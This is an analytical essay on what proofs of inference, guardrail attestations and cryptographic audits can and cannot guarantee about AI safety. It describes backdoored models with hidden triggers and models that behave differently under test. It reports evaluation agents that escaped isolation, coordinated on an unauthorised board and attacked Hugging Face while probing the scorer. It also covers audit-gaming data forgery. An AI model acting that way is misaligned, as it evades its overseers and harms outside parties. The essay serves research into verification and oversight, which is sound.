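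Proofs of correct execution can reduce harmful answers by preventing a provider from secretly substituting a worse model. Suppose the committed model gives a harmful answer to a share q of requests, a cheaper substitute does so for a share p, and the provider secretly uses the substitute for a share s of requests. Without proofs, customers receive harmful answers at a rate of (1 − s)q + sp. If every answer carries a proof and every customer checks it, substitution stops and the rate is q, a reduction of s(p − q). With invented figures of q = 2 percent, p = 10 percent and s = 5 percent, the rate falls from 2.4 to 2 percent. The reduction could be large where substitution is common and the substitute is dangerous. If the provider was already honest, s is zero and the proofs do not change the rate. In both cases, the committed model still gives harmful answers to 2 percent of requests.

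Lagrange also promises to turn AI from a black box into a transparent system. A zero-knowledge proof is an odd tool for this, since by design it reveals nothing about why the model gave its result. Publishing the weights would not explain much either, because billions of numbers do not show a reader how the model reaches its decisions.

### False answers, hidden triggers and a break-in

A false answer can have a valid proof, as the French technology site menow.fr points out in its report on Anthropic's FlashProve. If a model has learned a wrong drug dose, it will state that dose, and the proof will confirm that the model gave that answer.

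The airport article opens with an autonomous luggage loader hitting a Boeing 777 because of a single corrupted command. Whether a proof could have prevented the collision depends on where the fault occurred. If someone corrupted the command after the model issued it, the command would not match its proof, and a loader that checked proofs before moving would not move. If the data the model received was already corrupted, the model would have run correctly on bad data, the proof would pass and the loader would hit the aircraft. A loader that moves first and stores the proof to be checked later would hit the aircraft in both cases, although investigators would have better evidence of what happened.

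A planted trigger is harder to find than an ordinary error. Suppose someone tampers with the training data so that a model writes secure computer code unless the request contains a certain string of eight letters, in which case it inserts a flaw. The behaviour is in the weights, so the commitment covers it. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester who sends 100,000 requests, each with a different random string, has about one chance in two million of hitting the trigger. The model passes the test, and the provider then attaches valid proofs to both the secure code and the flawed code, since the same weights produced both.

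Lagrange's own documentation lists the danger of AI systems developing one strategy for passing safety tests and another for deployment. Proofs of inference protect against one version of this, in which the provider swaps the tested model for another. They do not help if the same weights behave differently in testing and deployment. If someone later discovered what triggers the change, however, the proofs would be useful, because anyone who had kept them could tell which past answers came from the compromised model.

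In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

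If OpenAI had attached a proof of correct execution to every token those agents produced, every proof would have passed, because each message on the board and each command in the attack would have been a correct output of the committed model. The trouble came from what the intended model did, not from a substituted one, so the proofs would have shown which model acted without preventing any of its actions. This is an inference from what such proofs certify, not a finding of METR's.

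Proofs of inference might not even have identified the attacker sooner. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. An intruder has no reason to send its victim a proof along with a malicious command, so Hugging Face would have had nothing to check. OpenAI could have searched its proofs, but it could search its ordinary logs too. Proofs would have mattered if outsiders had doubted those logs, for instance in a dispute over which model was responsible. Stopping the attack would have required isolation that held, or monitoring that detected the board.

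### Proof that a system meets a specification

Another line of research uses "provably safe" in a stricter sense, in which a proof can rule out harmful behaviour. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro used the phrase this way in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, set out a framework for a family of such approaches. Each aims to produce a quantitative safety guarantee using a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which is the property the system must have; and a verifier, which shows that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

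A driverless baggage vehicle at an airport might have the specification that it never hits a parked aircraft. The world model states that the vehicle travels at no more than 8 metres per second and that its brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second, so it needs at most 8² / (2 × 4) = 8 metres to stop. A verifier can prove that a controller which brakes fully whenever an aircraft is within 10 metres always stops the vehicle in time, whatever the steering AI commands. This proof covers every situation in the world model. A proof of inference would certify only that the steering model produced a given command, so it could certify a command to continue whether the aircraft was 50 metres away or 5.

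The guarantee is only as good as the world model. On ice the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 1 metre per second each second, so it would need 32 metres to stop and would hit the aircraft even though the proof contained no error. Under the framework, the world model should therefore overestimate the possible effects where feasible, which here means assuming ice all year round and braking at 40 metres. The vehicle is then safe, but needlessly slow in summer. The framework also allows a distribution over world models. If the tarmac is dry with a probability of 95 percent and icy otherwise, the controller that brakes at 10 metres gets a guarantee of 95 percent, even if the proof for dry tarmac is perfect.

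*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a world model with only enough detail for the specification and the setting where the system will operate. That makes the programme plausible for vehicles but much harder for a general chatbot. The chatbot's specification would have to define harm in a conversation, and its world model would have to include what people do after reading its replies.

*Containment Verification* (2026) deals with this difficulty by leaving the conversation out. It gives a formal safety guarantee for an AI agent that does not depend on the agent's alignment. All the agent's effects on the outside world must pass through a verified boundary that admits only certain actions. The guarantee does not cover truthfulness, non-deception or non-manipulation, because judging them means interpreting what the agent writes, and the method deliberately discards that information. It also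 does not cover operating system faults, hardware faults or direct calls that bypass the boundary. An agent that found a way around the boundary, as the agents in the July evaluation found ways out of their isolation, would therefore be outside the guarantee. The theorem concerns a mathematical model of the software, not the running Python program. Even so, a guarantee that certain actions cannot pass the boundary is closer to what most people mean by "safe" than any proof of inference.

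Two other papers from 2026 argue that verification has limits that better engineering cannot remove. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* considers a guardrail, a program that decides whether each program an agent writes may run on a computer. The paper shows that no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every other one, when "dangerous" is defined by what a program does, not by how its code looks. For example, a program might start a calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. To classify that program correctly, the guardrail must determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. A blacklist does worse, because a finite list cannot contain the infinitely many programs that have the same dangerous effect.

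*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed formal verifier must fail to certify some sufficiently complex cases that comply with a policy, however much computing power it has. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

Neither result affects the baggage vehicle. Both show that no checker can be perfect in every case, but guaranteed safe AI does not need one, because a verifier may reject whatever it cannot prove safe. This also rules out some harmless behaviour, as when the vehicle brakes for ice in July. The title of *Pandora's Toolbox* is therefore broader than its theorem about guardrails, which still allows safe agents that cannot do everything a user might want.

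FlashProve shows how easily the two meanings of "provable" can be confused. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at two universities and the company StarkWare, and published it in November 2026. They used the Lean proof assistant to state the protocol and prove that it is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports. This formal verification applies to the proof protocol. The theorems are about whether a false claim about a computation could get past the verifier, and they would hold even if the model were dangerous. Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree, and the prover has not been formally checked. Someone who reads that FlashProve offers "provable inference" and has "formally verified" parts could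 easily conclude that Anthropic has proved something about how its models behave, which Anthropic has not claimed.

### Proofs that a safety check ran

The case is much stronger for a narrower claim, that a proof could show users whether an AI product's guardrail is running as advertised. Many AI products have guardrails that check requests, replies or actions and block those that break a rule. A user of somebody else's agent cannot see whether the guardrail is switched on, and a developer who advertises one may have skipped it or set it up wrongly.

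*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, built with an enclave. A public program, the wrapper, contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. When the developer loads the wrapper into the enclave, the enclave records a hash of its code. The developer then adds the private agent as a secret input. For each request, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail, and the enclave signs a document containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the request and response. The user computes both hashes from the public code and the conversation, compares them with the document and checks the signature. Users therefore learn which guardrail ran without seeing the developer's prompts.

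The researchers then attacked their own system by changing a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. The checks caught every change. Running inside the enclave made replies and guardrail checks 25 to 38 percent slower. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for the ordinary machine they tested it against. The slowdown and price are tolerable for a chatbot that gives financial advice, but perhaps not for a hobby project.

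What Jin and colleagues call a cryptographic proof is an enclave's attestation, so it rests on trust in the enclave's maker, in this case Amazon. In the experiments, the agent's main model was GPT-5.1 and the safety filter was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Both ran on outside services that the wrapper called over the internet. The attestation therefore covers the program that sent text to a service offering Llama Guard and acted on the reply, but not whether the service really ran Llama Guard. This is the problem of model substitution again, and the paper leaves users to decide whether they trust the service. A proof of inference from the service would show that it ran the model.

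The larger problem is that the filters make many mistakes. On examples from ToxicChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of the unsafe items, and 41 percent of the items it flagged were safe. The second guardrail, a fact-checking tool called Loki, caught 81 percent of the false answers in another dataset but also rejected 39 percent of the true ones. An attestation that one of these tools ran gives no more assurance about the content than the tool itself does.

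Users can check the hash only if the guardrail's code is public, so a dishonest developer can test harmful drafts on a private copy until one passes. If each draft had an independent 46 percent chance of passing, at least one of five drafts would pass about 95 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that has bypassed its guardrail and misleads its users while presenting valid attestations. They conclude that their system "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety", and they want users to insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommended.

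A check gives a stronger guarantee if it is a definite rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes neural guardrails, usually a second language model acting as a judge, from symbolic ones, which enforce specific requirements. A neural guardrail makes violations less likely but cannot guarantee that an agent will never commit one. A symbolic guardrail can enforce its requirement, but according to the paper, nobody had established whether existing ones cover what real deployments need.

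For a rule that a computer can evaluate, a zero-knowledge proof could do the enclave's job. The statement from the start of this subject needs only one more condition:

> I know weights W and randomness r such that C = Commit(W; r), y = M_W(x) and G(x, y) = 1.

Here G is a public rule that gives 1 if the output is allowed and 0 if it is not. For the baggage vehicle, let the output y be 1 for "go" and 0 for "stop", and let s be 1 if the nearest aircraft is at least 40 metres away and 0 otherwise. The rule becomes the equation y(1 − s) = 0, together with a range check, like the one in the loan example, that forces the prover to use the true value of s. No prover can then produce an acceptable proof for "go" when the nearest aircraft is 5 metres away. If G is itself a large neural filter, the prover must also prove the filter's whole computation, and the proof does not remove the filter's errors.

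This would give an airport roughly the record that the magazine article describes, one "confirming that the action complied with safety rules". It takes more than the three properties that Inference Labs lists for its Proof of Inference, because someone has to write the rule and build it into the statement being proved. The guarantee then covers the distance the sensor reported, so it doesn't protect against a faulty sensor. The vehicle must also refuse any command that arrives without a valid proof. Under those conditions, a proof about one output can prevent a specified harm, but only by enforcing the rule, which an ordinary line of code in the vehicle could also do. The proof is worth using if the airport has reason to doubt whoever runs the check.

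### Why it still matters which model ran

Proponents have a good reply to most of this: a safety claim applies to a particular model and is useless to a customer who gets a different one. Help Net Security notes that an outside tester cannot confirm that the company serves the same model the tester evaluated. In the earlier calculation, the tester measures q, the tested model's rate of harmful answers, but customers experience that rate only if s, the share of substituted answers, is zero. Proofs of inference can enforce that condition, which further testing cannot do.

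Anthropic limits its own claims for FlashProve to correct execution. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists four uses that the company suggests: independent evaluators could confirm that the model they test is the one on offer, operators could detect a compromised server, someone could show that a particular model had carried out a security analysis, and regulators could enforce a requirement to serve only approved models. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that developers have their own reason to want such proofs, as protection against insiders who tamper with a deployed model. This is a safety benefit, because an employee who secretly replaced a careful model with a sabotaged one could do a great deal of harm, and the proofs would stop matching from the first altered reply.

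The reply makes identity a precondition of safety claims, but a safety claim can be false even when that precondition holds. The reply also assumes that the evaluator tested the integer version of the model, which is the version the proofs cover. FlashProve handles only conversations of at most 1,024 tokens, so an evaluator who tested longer ones would have to repeat the tests within that limit or show that the difference in length does not matter.

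Some people in the industry make the same criticism more bluntly. Dora Noda, a software engineer who writes for the blockchain infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, argued in 2026 that decentralised AI had "spent five years answering the wrong question". Its projects, including zkML systems, had worked on proving that a computation happened, while a company buying AI wants to know "is the model any good?" Noda was praising Gensyn's Judge, a new product that is supposed to supply verifiable evaluations, so the criticism was also an advertisement, but it is right. The distinction between proving a computation and showing that a model is good is easily lost, as it is in another of Noda's posts. There Noda asks how anyone can be certain of a lending platform's risk calculation if the model behind it was "flawed, manipulated, or simply opaque", and offers zkML as the solution. A proof would expose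 manipulation of the committed model's results, but it would not fix a flawed model, and a zero-knowledge proof would not make an opaque one easier to inspect.

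## "Auditable": what a certified audit result shows

In an ordinary audit, an outsider examines a company's records and reports the findings. Several firms now promise an audit in which the company proves that its model is fair, accurate or compliant, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing the records. The *zkML* product page of Polyhedra, a proof software company, offers proof that an AI system does not use sensitive attributes such as race or gender in its decisions, "without exposing the model logic". Chainscore Labs' marketing article *Why zkML Makes AI Models Accountable* likewise promises proof that a credit model "didn't use prohibited features".

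### Leaving out a column

The second lender in the loan example, which subtracts 4 points for applicants from one district, could truthfully make this claim. Its model does not take race as an input, and because the architecture is public, a proof of inference shows that the score depended only on income, missed payments and the district flag. If the model did have a column for race, the lender could prove that the column's weight is zero, as the first lender could for the district flag.

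Suppose that 1,000 people apply, all with an income of 4 and one missed payment. Of the 200 who live in the district, 160 belong to a racial minority, compared with 80 of the 800 who live elsewhere. The lender refuses everyone from the district, with a score of 2, and approves everyone else, with a score of 6.

| | Minority applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| From the district (refused) | 160 | 40 |
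| From elsewhere (approved) | 80 | 720 |
| Approval rate | 33 percent | 95 percent |

All 1,000 applicants have the same finances and the model never receives anyone's race, yet minority applicants are far less likely to get a loan. The district flag acts as a proxy for race, as a postcode often can. Removing the flag would solve the problem here, but a model with hundreds of inputs may use other proxies, such as schools or shopping habits.

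A proof about outcomes is more useful. One common measure, demographic parity, compares the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision. The gap here is 61 percentage points, so this lender could not prove that its gap on these applicants is below 5 points. Computing the gap requires the race of every person in the test data, so an audit for discrimination needs the column that the advertised proof shows to be missing.

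Somebody also has to choose the measure, because a proof can certify a model's result on a given measure but not whether the law or fairness requires that measure. Equalized odds, an alternative to demographic parity, compares the groups' error rates, such as how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid. If 90 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other would repay, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, since it makes no errors, but it would have a demographic parity gap of 20 points.

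### Secrecy and transparency

According to Polyhedra, zkML lets anyone verify a model "without revealing how the output was generated", and the company presents this as a new standard of accountability. But a refused applicant mainly needs to know how the model reached its decision, and zero knowledge keeps that from her. Later in its article, under the heading "The Bear Case", Chainscore Labs concedes that the model remains a black box, that regulators cannot audit its decision logic and that verification "can mask embedded biases". A table in the same article lists a hash of the training data as an advantage of zkML, although a hash only fixes the data and reveals nothing about its quality.

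In a confidential audit, an auditor who receives a proof learns only the answer to a question written in advance, whereas someone reading a company's books may notice a problem nobody had thought to ask about. The provider can also decline to answer.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, make the best case for secrecy by examining the alternatives. A provider could publish its data, weights and random seed so that anyone could repeat the training, but that gives away trade secrets and is often impossible with medical records. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute on data that they hide from one another, but guarding against dishonest participants requires them to exchange far more data. By the researchers' rough estimate, training one eight-layer image network this way could require 5 petabytes of traffic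 and cost $450,000. A trusted third party could inspect everything, but it would need great expertise and strong security, and both sides would have to trust it. Often nobody qualifies, and the choice is then between a confidential audit and no audit.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe the same conflict between an auditor's need to see a system and a company's duty to protect data and trade secrets. They claim less for the proofs than marketers do. In their framework, a proof can make one fact about a model auditable without making the model transparent. The proof supplies evidence about a well-defined computation, such as whether an approved model produced a given result from approved data, and a human auditor then decides what that evidence means for compliance.

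### How certification works

Certification usually has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment C to its model.
2. The provider runs the committed model on an audit dataset, a set of examples with known correct answers.
3. The provider proves that the result meets an agreed limit, and the auditor approves C.
4. After deployment, the provider attaches a proof of inference against C to each answer.

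For accuracy, the statement in the third step is:

> I know weights W and randomness r such that C = Commit(W; r) and M_W is wrong on at most a fraction t of the examples in S.

Here S is the audit dataset and t is the limit, and the auditor knows both. For a fairness audit, the condition on wrong answers becomes a condition on the demographic parity gap.

zkAudit, the system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built, also covers the training. The provider commits to every training example and then proves each step of the training: the model's predictions on a batch of examples, the corrections that follow from its errors, and the change to the weights. Public random numbers fix the order of the examples, because a trainer who controls the order can plant hidden behaviour. Once the provider has published the commitments and proofs, a user can send any function of the data and weights. The provider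 computes it and publishes the result with a proof that it used the same data and weights.

The researchers tested zkAudit on image classifiers and a small film recommender. The classifiers' accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of ordinary training. One audit, which cost $108, checked that no image in a training set of 1,020 flower pictures resembled a copyright holder's picture. Another cost $8,456 and trained the recommender twice to see how its behaviour would change under different conditions. The researchers compare this with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit for an S&P 500 company. The comparison favours zkAudit, because the recommender learned from only about 900,000 film ratings.

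The copyright audit also depends on the software used to detect resemblance, and it covers only the committed images. Training in zkAudit can start from random weights or from a pretrained public model. If it starts from a pretrained model, an audit showing that a photographer's work is not among the committed flower pictures doesn't show whether her work was used to train the earlier model.

Confidential-PROFITT, which Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2022, certifies the fairness of decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* presents it as an example of proving a constraint on the training process. The provider trains the tree with a method designed to produce fair trees, adjusting how strongly the method favors fairness, and commits to the tree and the training data. It then proves,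 without revealing either, that the paths of the training examples through the tree satisfy the fairness limits. These limits can be based on demographic parity or equalized odds. The guarantee assumes that the provider commits to its real training data.

### Training data made to pass

In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed what can happen without that assumption. They assume a dishonest provider that can choose any weights and training data, and an auditor that follows the rules but can see neither. The provider may also know some or all of the audit dataset before it commits to a model. This is realistic because many certification papers use public datasets, and a company that tests a supplier's model typically gives the supplier the test data, which the supplier can receive before finishing its model.

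The paper's main example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims and must pass an accuracy audit. The attack works the same way for a lender that wants to refuse as many people as possible. Suppose the audit dataset includes an applicant with an income of 4 and one missed payment, and the correct decision is to approve. The lender adds this applicant to its training data with the correct answer. It then adds four invented neighbours, two with incomes of 3.5 and 4.5 and one missed payment, and two with an income of 4 and either half a missed payment or one and a half. It labels all four "refuse" and repeats these steps for every other example in the audit dataset.

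A decision tree that keeps splitting the data until it has separated all the approvals from all the refusals must draw a tight box around each approved audit example. Luck and colleagues prove that such a tree gets every audit example right and approves a new applicant only if she is within the chosen distance, here 0.5, of an audit example on every input. If the inputs are whole numbers, she has to match the example exactly, which could easily happen with two inputs but hardly ever with twenty. For 1,000 audit examples and twenty inputs, the lender needs 40,000 invented rows, which a short program can write.

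Every step of the certification still succeeds. The lender holds the committed weights, the tree gives the correct answers on the audit dataset, and each later refusal comes from the certified model. A proof of training would also pass, because the lender trained the tree correctly on the forged data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that zkAudit does not protect against manipulated data either.

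Luck and colleagues tested the attack on six public datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. They set aside 30 percent of each dataset as fresh data, used 1,000 examples for the audit (500 for the smallest dataset) and trained on the rest. To make the models as inaccurate as possible, they gave the invented neighbours the opposite of the correct answer and reversed the labels on the ordinary training data. In one case, the model scored over 99 percent in the audit but under 30 percent on fresh samples from the same population, where random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50 percent.

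The version that imitates the insurer is less dramatic but more plausible. In the employment dataset, the model's denial rate rose towards 100 percent on fresh cases but stayed close to an honest model's in the audit. Its true accuracy fell only to about 60 percent, because denial was the correct answer in about 60 percent of cases.

A similar forgery defeated the fairness audit. The researchers gave the audit examples random labels, so that men and women received favourable decisions equally often, and labelled the neighbours by sex. The gap in favourable decisions between the sexes was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1, the largest possible, when the model was in use. An audit that also tested accuracy would probably catch this version, since the model's answers on the audit data are random, but it might miss a subtler one.

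Their third attack needs no audit data. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model, usually by adding random noise. Confidential-DPproof, another system from Shamsabadi and colleagues, certifies that a provider trained with the right amount of noise. In the attack, the provider puts many copies of one person's record into the training data. The noise is then too weak to hide that person, but the certificate remains valid.

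An auditor might ask for proof that the training data resembles the audit data. Researchers have proposed proofs of statistical tests for this, including Welch's t-test, which checks whether two samples could have the same average. Luck and colleagues passed the test by adding more copies of the audit examples to the training data until the forged rows barely affected the averages. They prove that this always works for Welch's test. The forgery also usually passed a test that compares how widely values spread. The forged data often matched the audit data more closely than honest data did. Welch's test statistic is larger when two averages differ more. For age in one group of the employment data, it was 0.65 for honest training data and 0.003 for the forgery.

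A match that close might look suspicious, but the provider can make it less close at some risk of failing the audit. The proof covers a broad class of tests but not every possible one. A rule against duplicate records might help, although a provider could probably get around it by altering each copy slightly.

The evidence is strongest for decision trees, where it includes a theorem as well as experiments. A modified attack also worked on XGBoost, a method that combines many trees. Neural networks were harder to control. On the employment data, the attacked networks averaged 88.8 percent in the audit and 69.8 percent on fresh data. That 19-point gap would still badly mislead an auditor, but it is far smaller than the gap for trees. Nobody has yet shown how the attack scales to large language models.

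### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published audit schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Confidential-PROFITT, Confidential-DPproof and P2NIA are vulnerable as described. In P2NIA, the provider sends the auditor both the test examples and the model's answers, without any cryptographic proof. The other three schemes certify accuracy, and include ezDPS and zkCNN, a system for image networks. Their papers do not make clear when the provider sees the test data, but they mention tests on public datasets, where the attack would work.

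The other three resist the attack, Kang and colleagues' escrow protocol because the provider commits to its model first. OATH, a fairness system, also audits the requests that customers send after deployment, so it does not rely only on a test the provider may have seen. FairProof gives each customer a certificate about how the model treats cases similar to their own. It needs no audit dataset, but it offers no assurance before deployment.

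None of the attacks broke a proof system or a commitment. Luck and colleagues say that the earlier schemes are not technically incorrect, but that their guarantees may not match what a real audit needs. Nicolas Papernot, one of the team, co-wrote both Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof, so he is partly correcting his own work. The nine papers are a selection, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all such schemes are vulnerable.

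### Fresh data for a fixed model

A provider cannot build its model's answers around the audit questions if it commits to the model before the auditor draws the audit dataset at random. The provider then proves the model's score on that dataset. Luck and colleagues prove that a protocol in this order is secure with any suitable proof system and commitment, so the accuracy schemes in their review could adopt it without new cryptography. zkAudit also allows this order, since the user sends the audit function after the provider has committed, but the user has to supply examples that the provider has not seen.

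A public benchmark doesn't work for an audit because the provider could have trained the model on it. A secret dataset usually works only once, because the provider sees the questions during the audit and can build its next model around them. The auditor can then collect new data for each audit, hide the questions from the provider with multi-party computation, or keep auditing on real customers' requests. All three options add cost or complexity.

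Changing the order does not fix the privacy certificate, because the certificate covers the training itself and the provider necessarily chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, and the provider could prove that every record has a different person's signature. This would prevent copying, but they leave open how to do it efficiently and whether it would stop other forgeries.

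The order also determines whether ordinary statistics apply. Suppose the auditor draws n independent examples after the provider has fixed the model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured error rate is lower than the true one by ε or more:

> probability ≤ e^(−2nε²)

To keep this chance at or below δ, the auditor needs

> n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

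For a margin ε of 0.02 and a risk δ of 0.01, the auditor needs n = ln(100) / (2 × 0.02²), or about 5,760 fresh examples. If the auditor accepts only models with a measured error of at most 3 percent, a model with a true error of 5 percent or more has at most a 1 in 100 chance of passing. The size of the model or the population does not affect n. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises n only to about 8,640, but halving ε instead quadruples it to about 23,000.

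The attack depends heavily on the provider seeing the test examples before committing to a model. By the same inequality, a model with 30 percent accuracy would have less than a 1 in 10^400 chance of scoring 99 percent on 1,000 examples drawn after the commitment. The forged trees reached such scores because the provider fitted them to the examples, which breaks the inequality's assumption of independence.

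An honest provider can fail an audit by bad luck, so the protocol of Luck and colleagues accepts a measured error slightly above the limit. With 10,000 examples, a limit of 5 percent and a margin of 2 percentage points, a model passes if its measured error is 7 percent or less. The certificate then guarantees only that the true error is at most 9 percent. The chance of failing a model that meets the 5 percent limit is below 1 in 1,000, as is the chance of passing one whose true error is above 9 percent.

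A published sample size means little without the accepted risk of error. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to check whether a recommender was suppressing an item, by estimating the item's rank from a random sample. They used 600 samples for a margin of 5 points and 14,979 for a margin of 1 point. Those sample sizes allow a 10 percent chance of a larger error in either direction, ten times the risk in the example above. The actual errors were much smaller, at 1.1 and 0.1 points, because the inequality is cautious.

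Auditing fairness takes more data because the auditor has to estimate a rate for each group. With the same margin for each rate and the same overall risk, the auditor needs about 7,490 examples from the smaller group, according to the formula that Luck and colleagues derive. If that group makes up 5 percent of applicants, a simple random sample needs about 150,000 people to include that many. Sampling each group separately takes far fewer people, if the auditor can identify who belongs to each group.

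Retries also weaken the guarantee. A provider that fails an audit can change its model slightly, commit again and ask for another. If a bad model has a 1 in 100 chance of passing each time, a provider that tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of passing at least once, even if every audit uses fresh data. The auditor should therefore count the attempts and publish the failures along with the certificate.

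### One distribution and one property

An audit done in the right order supports a claim about one measured property of one fixed model on one population of cases. If the lender's certificate is based on applications from a year of low unemployment, it does not cover a recession, when applicants with the same incomes and missed payments default more often. The model and the commitment would be unchanged and every proof of inference would still pass, but the certified error rate would be out of date.

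The test data also needs correct answers. For loans, the auditor can see whether approved applicants repaid but not whether refused ones would have. If the auditor uses old decisions as the answers, a model that copies an old prejudice scores well. For a chatbot, people may disagree about the right answer to a question and about which questions the test should represent. Certification therefore suits models that repeatedly make one type of decision much better than it suits general assistants.

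Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a machine-learning system could cheat an audit as Volkswagen cars did in the scandal of 2015, when they were found to run differently during emissions tests than on the road. Proofs of inference rule out only swapping the model after the audit. Testing on fresh random samples of real requests would make it hard for a single model to behave differently in the audit, because the test cases would look like other requests. An auditor who writes artificial test questions loses this protection, since the model may be able to recognise them.

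Even a perfect random sample provides little evidence about rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one request out of 10,000, that adds 0.01 percentage points to its error rate, far less than the 2-point margin in the example. An audit of 5,760 requests would have a 56 percent chance of missing every such request.

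## How practical proofs for large language models are

In the last step of the certification procedure, the provider attaches a proof of inference to every answer it sends after deployment, so the procedure works only if somebody can afford the computing needed to generate them all. A few years ago, nobody could have afforded this for a useful language model.

In January 2023, Modulus Labs, the startup behind the AI Arena proofs, measured the time and memory that six proof systems needed to prove runs of simple neural networks of increasing size (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023, *The Cost of Intelligence*). The largest networks had about 18 million parameters, or weights, while the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. The researchers concluded that commercial use would need a prover built for machine learning.

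Several groups have since built one. The table shows the main systems of 2025 and 2026.

| System and model | Hardware | Speed (tokens per second) | Proof size | Time to verify | Public code | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | — | 2.9 | — | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes | Lagrange |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | — | 1.4 | — | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes | Lagrange |
| VerInf, Llama 4 Maverick | — | 0.02 | — | — | — | Cited by Anthropic |
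| Attestable, a different model | — | 53 to 77 | — | — | No | Attestable |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | about 110 | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes | Anthropic |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 65 | 141 to 362 MB | 19 to 40 s | Yes | Solberg |

The figures for VerInf and Attestable come from Infobae's account of Anthropic's technical report. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token. Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026, gives its speeds for an alpha version and has not published the code, so outsiders cannot check the speeds. Anyone with the right graphics processor (GPU) can rerun FlashProve and Sable.

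### DeepProve and "production-grade"

In a press release announcing that it was open-sourcing DeepProve, Lagrange Labs called the software the first "production-grade" zkML system to generate over 12 million proofs. The number of proofs does not show how large the models were, because a proof about a tiny classifier counts the same as one about a chatbot.

Lagrange's research paper on DeepProve, for the 2026 security conference CCS, reports proving speeds of 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. At those speeds, proving a 300-token reply takes 1 minute 43 seconds for GPT-2 and three and a half minutes for Gemma 3. Splitting the work among several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute, which would cut the time to about ten seconds. The proofs cover every generated token, and the paper reports no significant loss of accuracy.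 DeepProve therefore works for small language models, but the published speeds do not show that it is ready for the large ones people usually mean by "AI".

DeepProve saves a lot of computation by proving that the finished reply is correct instead of proving each step of writing it. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 100, recomputing everything at each step would mean processing 100 tokens, then 101, and so on up to 199, or 14,950 in total. But the prover already has the reply, and a language model predicts the next token at every position of a text in a single pass. The prover can therefore process 199 tokens once and check that the model would have chosen each token of the reply. With Sable, the work of proving likewise depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it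 the model wrote.

### How FlashProve works

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. Making and checking a proof takes four steps.

1. The researchers replace the model with an integer version, in which table lookups stand in for operations such as exponentials. They tested Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, starting from weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits each.
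2. The prover commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and each customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment.
3. For each batch of 24 requests, the prover runs the integer model on up to 1,024 tokens per request, records the intermediate results and generates the proofs.
4. The customer checks a proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without a GPU.

Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters, far more than one GPU can hold. It is a mixture-of-experts model: its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, using about 16 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security, the prover loads the weights onto the GPU one layer-sized piece at a time, so it runs on one 80 GB GPU in a computer with about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

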